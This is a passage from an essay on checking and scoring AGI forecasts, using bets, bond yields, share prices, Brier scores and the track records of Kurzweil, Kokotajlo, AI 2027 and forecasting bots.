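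However, a bank loan would also provide money now that nobody would have to repay after extinction. Borrowing €10,000 at 10% interest for the same three years and eight months would mean repaying about €14,200, which is cheaper than the bet whatever the chance of extinction. The investor said he couldn't get an ordinary bank loan, and that his main motive was to show how seriously he took the danger. His bet is good evidence that he was sincere, but we can infer little from it about the exact probability he assigned to extinction. The sceptic also has to trust him to pay, because if he had to set aside €20,000 as security, he would have less to spend before extinction than if he had never bet.

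### Why AGI might raise interest rates

Bond markets involve far more money than any of these bets. In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that investors who expected transformative AI soon would push up long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either way, fewer people want to lend, and borrowers have to offer more. A standard formula in economics expresses this:

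r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth rate, and σ measures how much people dislike having lean years followed by rich ones. ρ is the rate at which they discount the future, which includes the chance of dying. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. If growth stays at 2%, a 5% yearly chance of extinction raises ρ to about 6% and the real rate to about 8%.

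Investors are uncertain, so Chow and colleagues also built a model in which AI might arrive in any year and then bring either 30% growth or, with 15% probability, extinction. In the model, a 50% chance of arrival within five years raised 30-year real rates by 13 percentage points compared with no prospect of such AI, and a 50% chance within ten years raised them by 6.5 points. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%, and real rates in the countries they studied had never passed 5%. They concluded that market prices were clearly inconsistent with timelines of under ten years. If the markets were wrong, anyone who bet against government bonds stood to make a great deal of money.

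That conclusion depends on what AI does after it arrives. The economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected growth of only 3.3% in 2030 even with rapid AI progress, up from 2.4% in 2025. By the formula, this would raise real rates by 0.9 points. Rates rose by about two points during 2022 alone, which Chow and colleagues attribute mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks. So bond prices could be evidence against explosive growth or extinction in the 2030s, but they provide little evidence about AGI that spreads slowly through the economy.

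The formula also treats everyone as one average saver. Maresca (2026), in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, modelled an economy in which savers differ and found that the safe interest rate could fall to nearly zero while growth rose from 2% to 11%. In the model, AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. People who rely on wages may expect to become poorer, so they keep buying safe bonds. Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection and replied that rich investors have more influence on prices. But in Maresca's model, the extra return on shares over safe bonds grows from 6% to more than 20%, so the gains from AI appear in the stock market rather than in the safe interest rate.

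Growth can also include new goods. If money in 2035 will buy medical treatments that don't exist today, even someone who expects to be rich has reason to save. In some economic models that include new goods, growth is fast while interest rates stay flat or fall.

### What yields did when companies released new models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines whether markets react to AI news. The July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields on American government bonds *fell* around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

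The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their date for general AI earlier. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13. Chance alone would produce a fall as large as the one around the 17 between 0.7% and 12% of the time, depending on the method and the number of days included. The pattern is probably real, but it is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument implies.

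Andrews and Farboodi considered several explanations. In the simplest model, each release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or nearly 1.5 points across all 30 releases, which they find surprisingly large. Maresca's account fits better, as does the possibility that AI makes rich people richer and they save most of the gain.

Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that investors expect AI-driven growth to improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. They found that the ten-year yield fell by 0.066 points in the three days around 17 AI model releases. If that were the main reason for the fall, the price of insurance against an American default should have moved too, but in Andrews and Farboodi's data it mostly didn't. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) further complicates the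 explanation, because it found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone could download.

Economists have drawn opposite conclusions from much the same result. In September 2025 the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted an earlier version of the paper, which also found falling yields, and answered the question in its title with "No" (*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025)). The 2026 version concludes that investors do take transformative AI seriously. Since economists disagree about whether a fall in yields means that investors believe in AGI, forecasters shouldn't revise their predictions much because of one. A rise to unprecedented levels would be more informative, but Sumner (2026), in *Basil Halperin on eclectically optimal policy*, noted in May that extremely high rates had not yet appeared.

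### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Shares tied to AI fell in autumn 2026. Share prices can fall even if nobody has changed their mind about what AI will be able to do, so the drop alone doesn't show that investors had lost faith in AGI.

A share price depends on expected profits and on the return investors demand for waiting. If a company will earn $10 billion a year for ever and investors demand 4%, it is worth $250 billion. If they demand 5%, it is worth $200 billion, a fifth less, even though its expected profits are the same. Chow and colleagues' reasoning implies that expecting rapid growth could itself cause such a fall, because it would raise interest rates. A forecaster should therefore check how much of the autumn's losses can be explained by changes in bond yields before treating them as evidence of what investors think about AI.

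AI companies' profits can disappoint even if the technology succeeds. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, one bettor expects a crash by 2029 because AI companies spend too much on data centres while their products become interchangeable. He still thinks subscription income could mostly hold up. If cheap competitors force prices down, AI companies could earn little even if AI does a large share of office work.

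Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting reaction in the S&P 500 or in the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia, even around releases that brought AGI forecasts forward, so share prices are a poor gauge of timelines in good years as well as bad. The fall in share prices may do more to delay AGI than to show that it is further away. If companies can't raise money cheaply, they will build fewer data centres, and forecasts that rely on ever more computing power will need later dates.

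### Saving, study and family plans

People change their plans when they learn that they will live longer or shorter lives. Chow and colleagues cite research from Malawi, where families saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which typically causes death at around 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. It would be natural for someone who expects AI to kill everyone within ten years to change their plans in a similar way.

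The evidence about people with short timelines is mostly anecdotal. In *Mourning a life without AI*, Jurkovic (2025) describes looking at his only pair of winter boots and thinking, "I will probably never buy winter boots again." He expects AGI to derail everyone's life plans, but living somewhere warm may also explain the thought. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has written that he bet against 30-year government bonds, a trade that follows from Chow and colleagues' argument. In an online discussion, by contrast, a university teacher who sees a high risk of some great threat to humanity planned to carry on as always, teaching and spending time with family. Another participant used short timelines to decide how to do good, but otherwise needed to "just exist day by day" to stay sane.

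Carrying on as usual can be sensible even for someone who expects AGI soon. For example, a worker's employer might match each dollar she pays into her pension. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will make the money worthless to her, either by causing human extinction or by making everyone rich, each dollar she pays in is still worth $1.20 on average (0.6 × $2), before any investment returns. Stopping makes sense only if she puts that chance above 50%. Leaving college or putting off having children is also hard to reverse if AGI comes late, and many people want a degree or children for reasons that don't depend on what happens in the 2040s.

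Believing that AGI is coming can be a reason to save less, if a person expects extinction or abundance, or to save more, if they expect to lose an office job in 2030 in a country with no new welfare payments. Researchers surveying believers would therefore have to ask which future they expect, and compare their saving with that of people of similar age and income. Career changes are even harder to interpret. A programmer who moves into AI safety may be acting on short timelines, but may also have found an interesting job among friends.

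### How far each check should move a forecast

Bets deserve the most weight of the three because their terms specify what has to happen and by when. A bet is best treated as a forecast that gives a minimum or maximum for the bettor's probability, adjusted for what the winnings would be worth after AGI. However, a handful of public bettors can't represent everyone who holds a view, and a dated prediction with a stated probability is better evidence of what its author thinks than a bet is.

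Interest rates are useful evidence about AGI mainly when they reach extreme levels. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2031. As a rough judgement, 30-year American real rates might have a 15% chance of passing 5% by the end of 2029 if AGI is that near, and a 3% chance if it isn't. Her probability would then rise to 77% if rates passed 5%, but fall only to 37% if they didn't. Share prices should change her estimate less in either direction, and an individual's pension or career choice should hardly change it.

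A forecaster can also use betting odds privately to check her own estimate. Before publishing a 40% chance that AGI arrives by a given deadline, she can ask herself whether she would stake $40 to win $60 if it does, with the money paid early enough to enjoy, and whether she would accept the other side of the bet. If she would happily take one side but refuse the other, 40% is not her real estimate.

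## Scoring the forecasts, and how earlier ones turned out

A forecaster's bets and pension plans can suggest whether she believes her published forecast, but only later events can show whether it was right. How to score the forecast depends on whether she gave probabilities, plain statements or a story with dates.

### Scoring probabilities

The usual method is the Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the first happens:

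[(0.8 − 1)² + (0.6 − 0)² + (0.3 − 0)²] ÷ 3 = (0.04 + 0.36 + 0.09) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.163

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

Forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 30% chance, and says so, expects a score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21. If she says 10% to look bold, or 50% to look cautious, she expects a worse score of 0.25.

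A score means little until someone else has answered the same questions. Suppose a sceptic gives each of the ten finished questions for 2028 to 2036 a 5% chance, and a believer gives each 40%. Lower scores are better. If none comes true, the sceptic scores 0.0025 and the believer 0.16. The sceptic still does better if two come true, scoring 0.18 against 0.20, but if three do, the believer scores 0.22 and the sceptic 0.27. Several of the questions share causes, so one deep recession could determine who scores better.

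Someone who gives a new welfare law a 20% chance if AGI arrives by 2031, and a 3% chance if it doesn't, will get a score for only one of those forecasts. Ten questions are also far too few to check calibration. A forecaster needs dozens of forecasts near 70% to learn whether events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

### Grading plain statements

Most public predictions about AI have no probability attached, so people grade them as hits, partial hits or misses. This grading loses information when the forecaster did give a probability. In *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of public forecasts, one entry gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, during 2025. The reviewer marked it false. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, that forecast scores 0.36, while a 99% forecast would have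 scored 0.98.

Counting hits also rewards people for predicting the obvious. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) tries to correct for this by multiplying two scores, one for correctness, from 0 to 2, and one for difficulty, from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). An obvious hit earns 2 points and a prescient one earns 10. However, people who guess wildly have little to lose, because a miss earns 0 however wild it was, and a half-right guess of the highest difficulty earns 5, more than the 4 for correctly stating what experts agreed on.

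Graders also disagree about what counts as a correct prediction. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published dozens of predictions about life in 2009. One grader picked ten at random and judged more than half of them at least weakly true. A reader who required every part of a prediction to be right gave the same ten a success rate of 10–20%. Both rules are defensible, but they were set after Kurzweil made his predictions.

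It helps to use several graders and to hide the author's name from them. Another check is to give half the graders the opposite of each prediction. If 60% of one group accept that "most pupils use a computer in every lesson" and 60% of the other group accept that most pupils don't, the graders are agreeing too easily.

### The pace multiplier

A scenario can describe the right changes and put them too early. The AI Futures Project therefore grades *AI 2027* by its speed. For one event, the simplest version is:

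pace = time the scenario allowed ÷ time the change took

In the scenario, AI companies reached valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was valued at $500 billion as of October, about six months after publication, so its valuation grew at roughly a third of the predicted pace. Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project combined such comparisons and estimated that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% of the scenario's pace.

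Dividing the remaining delays by the pace gives new dates:

new date = publication date + (predicted date − publication date) ÷ pace

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, puts the "takeoff" from fully automated coding to superintelligence between January and December 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. At 0.65 times that pace, the takeoff would start after about 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65), in December 2027, and end after about 51 months (33 ÷ 0.65), in mid-2029.

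The result depends heavily on how the forecasters average. They gave each category of prediction equal weight, which produced a pace of 58–66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule. In August 2026 the forecasters revised their estimate to roughly 70–90%. Applying the same formula to each figure gives these dates:

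| Pace | Source of the figure | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Early 2026, lowest average by category | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | Early 2026, headline figure | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 84% | Early 2026, median of individual predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 70% | August 2026, low end | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| 90% | August 2026, high end | March 2027 | April 2028 |

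All of these dates assume a constant pace. The forecasters doubted this because they expected AI companies' computing power and staff to grow more slowly in later years. To account for this slowdown, they moved the early-2026 result to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The method also works badly when the starting value changes. The forecasters lowered their estimate of how much AI was already speeding up software research in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was then close to their original estimate for early 2025, so measured progress looked very slow. Reality was behind the scenario, but describing this as a slow pace is misleading because the error was in the starting point.

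A forecaster who can keep changing the pace multiplier can defend almost any prediction by moving its date. Kurzweil also made predictions for 2019. They should come true in 2039 if technology moves at half the speed he expected, or in 2029 if he was ten years early. Many describe inventions that will stay in use once they exist, so his score will probably rise whichever theory is correct. A forecaster who uses a multiplier should set it at one review and test the new dates at the next.

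### Self-grading, AI graders and missing predictions

*Assessing Kurzweil* explains that Kurzweil boldly claimed success where outsiders saw failure because he knew what he had meant, while they had only his words. If he expressed a prediction badly, readers graded one he never intended. This lowered his score, because most random predictions are false. If he was vague, only charitable readers counted the prediction as correct. These are reasons to write clearly, but they don't justify accepting his own scores, because he could choose among the interpretations after seeing what happened.

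The AI Futures Project's review of *AI 2027* is a good example of self-grading. The forecasters published every comparison in a spreadsheet, admitted that some correct statements were already true when they wrote them, and disclosed a mistake in their graph. They still had to choose between two versions of one forecast. METR's time horizons at 80% success were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecasters' 2025 model, but 0.66 times the pace of the curve in their published graph. Readers in April 2025 saw the published curve, so a strict grader would use 0.66.

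The August review also covered different predictions. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, some of which had missed, and the computing power predictions for late 2025, and it split one estimate of AI's help with research into two. These may all be sensible improvements, but they mean that the rise from 65% to 70–90% can't be read as a measurement of AI progress speeding up. Grading the original list again alongside the new one would have separated any speed-up from the effect of changing the list.

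Leaving out predictions can flatter other scorecards too. By spring 2026 an independent tracker was following 53 predictions from *AI 2027*:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind schedule | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three groups make up 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%. Excluding predictions that are "emerging" or can't yet be tested, they make up 27 of 31, or 87%. Only four predictions count as behind schedule. However, the tracker's maintainer says most predictions about AI's abilities are running late, so a stricter grader might call some of the "emerging" ones late.

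In a scorecard for Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, Edison rates three predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. Edison discusses Aschenbrenner's expectation of $100 billion in annual AI revenue separately and leaves it out of the tally. The most generous count in spring 2026 put that revenue at about $60 billion, so including the prediction would have added a likely miss.

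AI can do much of the tedious work of grading, but early attempts were poor. The grader of *What 2026 Looks Like* had o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, do part of the work. It listed 29 predictions, and the grader accepted 23 of them, including two the grader had missed. But its marks, on a scale from 0 to 2, differed from the human ones by 0.75 on average, and it graded a prediction about 2030 before that year had arrived. The model could not search the web, and today's models are far better, so these results are weak evidence of how current models would do. In 2031, it would be sensible to have a person and an AI grade separately from the same written rules, and to publish every disagreement.

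### Technical predictions

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. It describes each year from 2022 to 2026. A grader found 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and spent about an hour grading them, relying mostly on intuition.

| Predictions for | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
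| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| **All three years** | **19** | **9** | **7** |

The totals here are sums of the yearly rows. The grader's printed totals, which include 8 partly right and 6 wrong, add up to only 33. The average correctness was 1.43 out of 2 as printed, or 1.34 when calculated from the rows. Either figure is impressive for a story that Kokotajlo never meant as a list of confident predictions. The share that was fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as expected when each year of a story builds on the one before.

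The grader's impression was that the claims about technology did better than those about society. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo about what he got right. Kokotajlo had foreseen that language models would become chatbots, that chatbots would then write notes to themselves before answering, and that several of them would work together and check one another's output. He called these groups "bureaucracies", and people now call them agents. He also predicted that useful AI assistants would arrive in 2026.

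Kokotajlo expected developers to build agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used coding, mathematics and web research instead. He also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 as companies opened new factories, but it got worse. Collier suggested that people who are optimistic about AI underestimate how long physical work takes. Kokotajlo disagreed, pointing out that he had predicted no self-driving cars. Waymo now provides half a million paid rides a week, so that prediction looks too cautious, whereas his chip forecast was too optimistic.

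*AI 2027* has so far been right about the direction of technical progress, but progress has been somewhat slower than it forecast. It predicted that AI agents in 2025 would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in use, and they were. It forecast a score of 85% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best system got 74.5%. It also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the AI Futures Project later estimated the lead among American companies at zero to two months.

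The 421 people who answered AI Digest's survey about 2025 did well on tests of AI. Epoch AI compares their median forecasts with the best scores by the end of the year:

| Test | Score when they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
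| SWE-bench Verified, real programming problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |

OpenAI released results for its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised three of the starting scores, so some people forecast with more information than others. Two of the median forecasts were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low.

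The same forecasters did worse on questions about risk. They gave median chances of 60%, 65% and 30% that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for hacking, autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score is (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) ÷ 3, or 0.258, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone by. Most of the penalty comes from the question about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, where forecasters wrongly doubted that AI would give much help to people without expert training.

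Whether people expect too much or too little from AI depends on who they are. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts. Of its 172 questions, 38 have been resolved. On average, the superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the progress AI made on three tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI experts had given it 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

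By contrast, most of the public predictions reviewed in *2025 in AI predictions* overestimated AI progress. Of the 12 about 2025, the reviewer judged one correct, one partly correct and ten at least mostly or probably false. Only one of those ten underestimated progress. The failures included Elon Musk's remark that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and a forecast of 75% on a test where the best score was 37.2%. The reviewer warns of a selection effect, because people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make dramatic short-term predictions. The tournament's organisers chose the questions and recorded everyone's answers, so its results are better evidence about forecasters in general.

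In the same tournament, the forecasters who underestimated AI overestimated progress in two other technologies. They expected machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram, but it cost $7.50. AI companies can release a better model to everyone in a day, but someone has to build each carbon-capture plant. Household robots and driverless cars are more like the plants, because someone has to build each one.

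### Social predictions

Kokotajlo's largest mistake in 2021 was about politics. He imagined AI-made propaganda becoming widespread from 2024, with companies and parties using AI to censor and persuade. By 2026, in his scenario, American liberals and conservatives used entirely separate technology. Some people did switch social networks, but mostly because of who owned and moderated them. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had extrapolated from a trend of technology companies openly siding with the left, which then stopped or reversed.

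He isn't certain the rest of the prediction failed. AI propaganda might be as common as he said without anyone noticing, since the people running networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. This makes a prediction about hidden influence nearly impossible to score. Separate app stores or payment systems for the two political camps would have been much easier to check.

*AI 2027* made similar errors. It predicted that by mid-2026 China's government would merge the country's AI projects and prioritize computing power. In August the forecasters acknowledged that, as far as they knew, this had not happened. *AI 2027* also greatly overestimated how much public attention to AI would grow. Respondents to the 2025 survey overestimated it too, but by less.

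Predictions about how many people use AI, and what they pay for it, have done better:

| Prediction | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regular chatbot users in 2026 (Kokotajlo, 2021) | Hundreds of millions | More than a billion |
| OpenAI's annual revenue, end of 2025 (*AI 2027*) | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 (survey median) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
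| Annual AI revenue, mid-2026 (Aschenbrenner, 2024) | $100 billion | At most about $60 billion by that spring |

Three of these four forecasts were too low. The survey's respondents underestimated revenue only a year ahead by nearly half, even though they were unusually optimistic about AI. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Revenue is a weak guide to the rest of society because it can grow through a small number of heavy users, such as programmers, without much change in other people's lives.

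Forecasts that jobs will soon disappear have a poor record. Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists is the best-known failure. *2025 in AI predictions* records a more extreme one, from a commentator who said that with six more months of improvement the AI agent Manus would "replace 50% of all white collar jobs". The reviewer also judged that Dario Amodei's early 2025 forecast that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months had failed. That verdict depends on what "90 percent of the code" means, because the reviewer didn't accept the number of lines as a fair measure.

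Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 are the best older test, because they were about daily life and many people graded them. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* asked volunteers to rate each one from true to false. They were to judge accuracy alone, ignoring how specific or trivial a prediction was, and to ignore the effects of Covid-19. According to Slashdot, 34 people made 3,078 judgements on 105 statements:

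| Verdict on predictions for 2019 | Share |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

The volunteers judged only about a quarter of his predictions for 2019 to be at least weakly true, whereas about half of his predictions for 2009 had been right. They agreed unanimously on five of the 2019 predictions, and judged all five false. His predictions about virtual reality hurt his score in particular, because he expected people to live much of their lives in it.

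The rule about Covid-19 mattered for Kurzweil's predictions that most teaching and most meetings would happen remotely. Both were false in 2019, but a grader could have called them true a year later because of the pandemic. Remote teaching had been possible for years, but few schools wanted it until they had to close, so a forecaster who had known exactly how good video calls would become could still have been wrong about schools in both years.

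Other futurists have done worse or have been impossible to grade. Luu scored a number of them and gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Luu couldn't score John Naisbitt, who drew trends from newspapers, because Naisbitt's predictions were too vague, but thought Naisbitt was probably better on the big picture than almost all the others. A vague forecaster can be worth reading, but readers can't use his record to decide how much to trust him.

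On this evidence, the least accurate social predictions have been about political and public reactions, and about AI soon replacing whole occupations or moving daily life into a new medium. These come true only if voters, employers or families change their behaviour by a fixed date. Predictions about use and revenue have done better, perhaps because individuals can start using a chatbot without waiting for anyone else. The sample is small and mostly covers people already interested in AI, so it justifies wider margins of error for predictions about politics and jobs but doesn't show exactly how much to adjust them.

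### AI as a forecaster

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters on questions whose answers are known within months. Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions without seeing each other's answers. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

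| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant. In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but when the bots won, they often won by larger margins. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that individual professionals took the top four places in summer and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. Adding weaker bots made the team worse, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

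An AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, for the first time in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). A year earlier, the professional forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he now says they are close. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but the Cup's leaderboard supports his view, with bots holding five of the top ten places in late August.

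Another comparison is less secure. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own test. However, the superforecasters had last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate from those. Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that entrants receive the market's current price. By 11 August, none of the 527 forecasters tested, including the superforecasters' median, had clearly beaten that price. A system could therefore match superforecasters on these questions by staying close to the market price.

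Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained human forecasters. That still holds on Metaculus, where bots have caught up with human forecasters but not overtaken them. However, the human lead that made the prediction look safe in 2025 has nearly disappeared.

These results are weak evidence of whether AI can forecast daily life in 2036. A typical tournament question was how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026, and the answer came within weeks. Metaculus also tells its own bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for a question about next month, but if AGI arrives, it could make a bot systematically wrong about the years that follow. Still, querying a bot costs very little, so anyone publishing predictions for 2031 could record a bot's answers alongside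 their own and later check which were more accurate.

It is also worth comparing forecasts with simple formulas. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat one formula that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or figures that change slowly, as do most questions about schools, housework and health visits. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend formula either. If a forecaster's figures for 2028 are no more accurate than an extension of the current trend, she has given readers no reason to prefer her figures for 2036.

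### Whether early accuracy has predicted later accuracy

Nobody has yet shown that people who were right about AI in the short run are right about its long-run effects. The tournament's organisers had hoped to use accuracy on early questions to decide whose views of distant risks deserved more trust. But the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of risk by 2100. The most and least accurate forecasters held similar views on average, so their records gave no reason to favour either side. This does not show that early accuracy fails to last, which can be tested only once the later questions have been resolved.

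The 2025 survey is similarly uninformative. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted faster progress on some tests than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with later dates did slightly better, by a margin that chance could explain. Even a clear win for one group would not have settled when AGI will arrive, because someone can predict test scores well and still doubt that the scores are good evidence about AGI.

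Individual forecasters have mixed records. Kurzweil's predictions did respectably over ten years and poorly over twenty. Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions were accurate on technology but weak on politics. *AI 2027* has also been weak on politics and fairly accurate on technology, though its technical predictions have come true somewhat more slowly than expected. Two overlapping scenarios from one person are limited evidence, but they suggest scoring forecasters separately on each subject. A good record on AI development is a much weaker reason to trust someone's predictions about elections than their predictions about AI.

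Kokotajlo told Collier that his record should persuade people to some extent, but not completely. He noted that *AI 2027* covers fewer years than his earlier essay but more changes in technology, including AI that takes over its own development. His past success came when people still did the research, which they no longer do in the later parts of *AI 2027*.

A better test is due in 2030, when the tournament's next set of questions will be scored. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Other questions cover the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, so the results will also show whether the forecasters who were most accurate up to 2025 did better than the rest on a measure of ordinary life.
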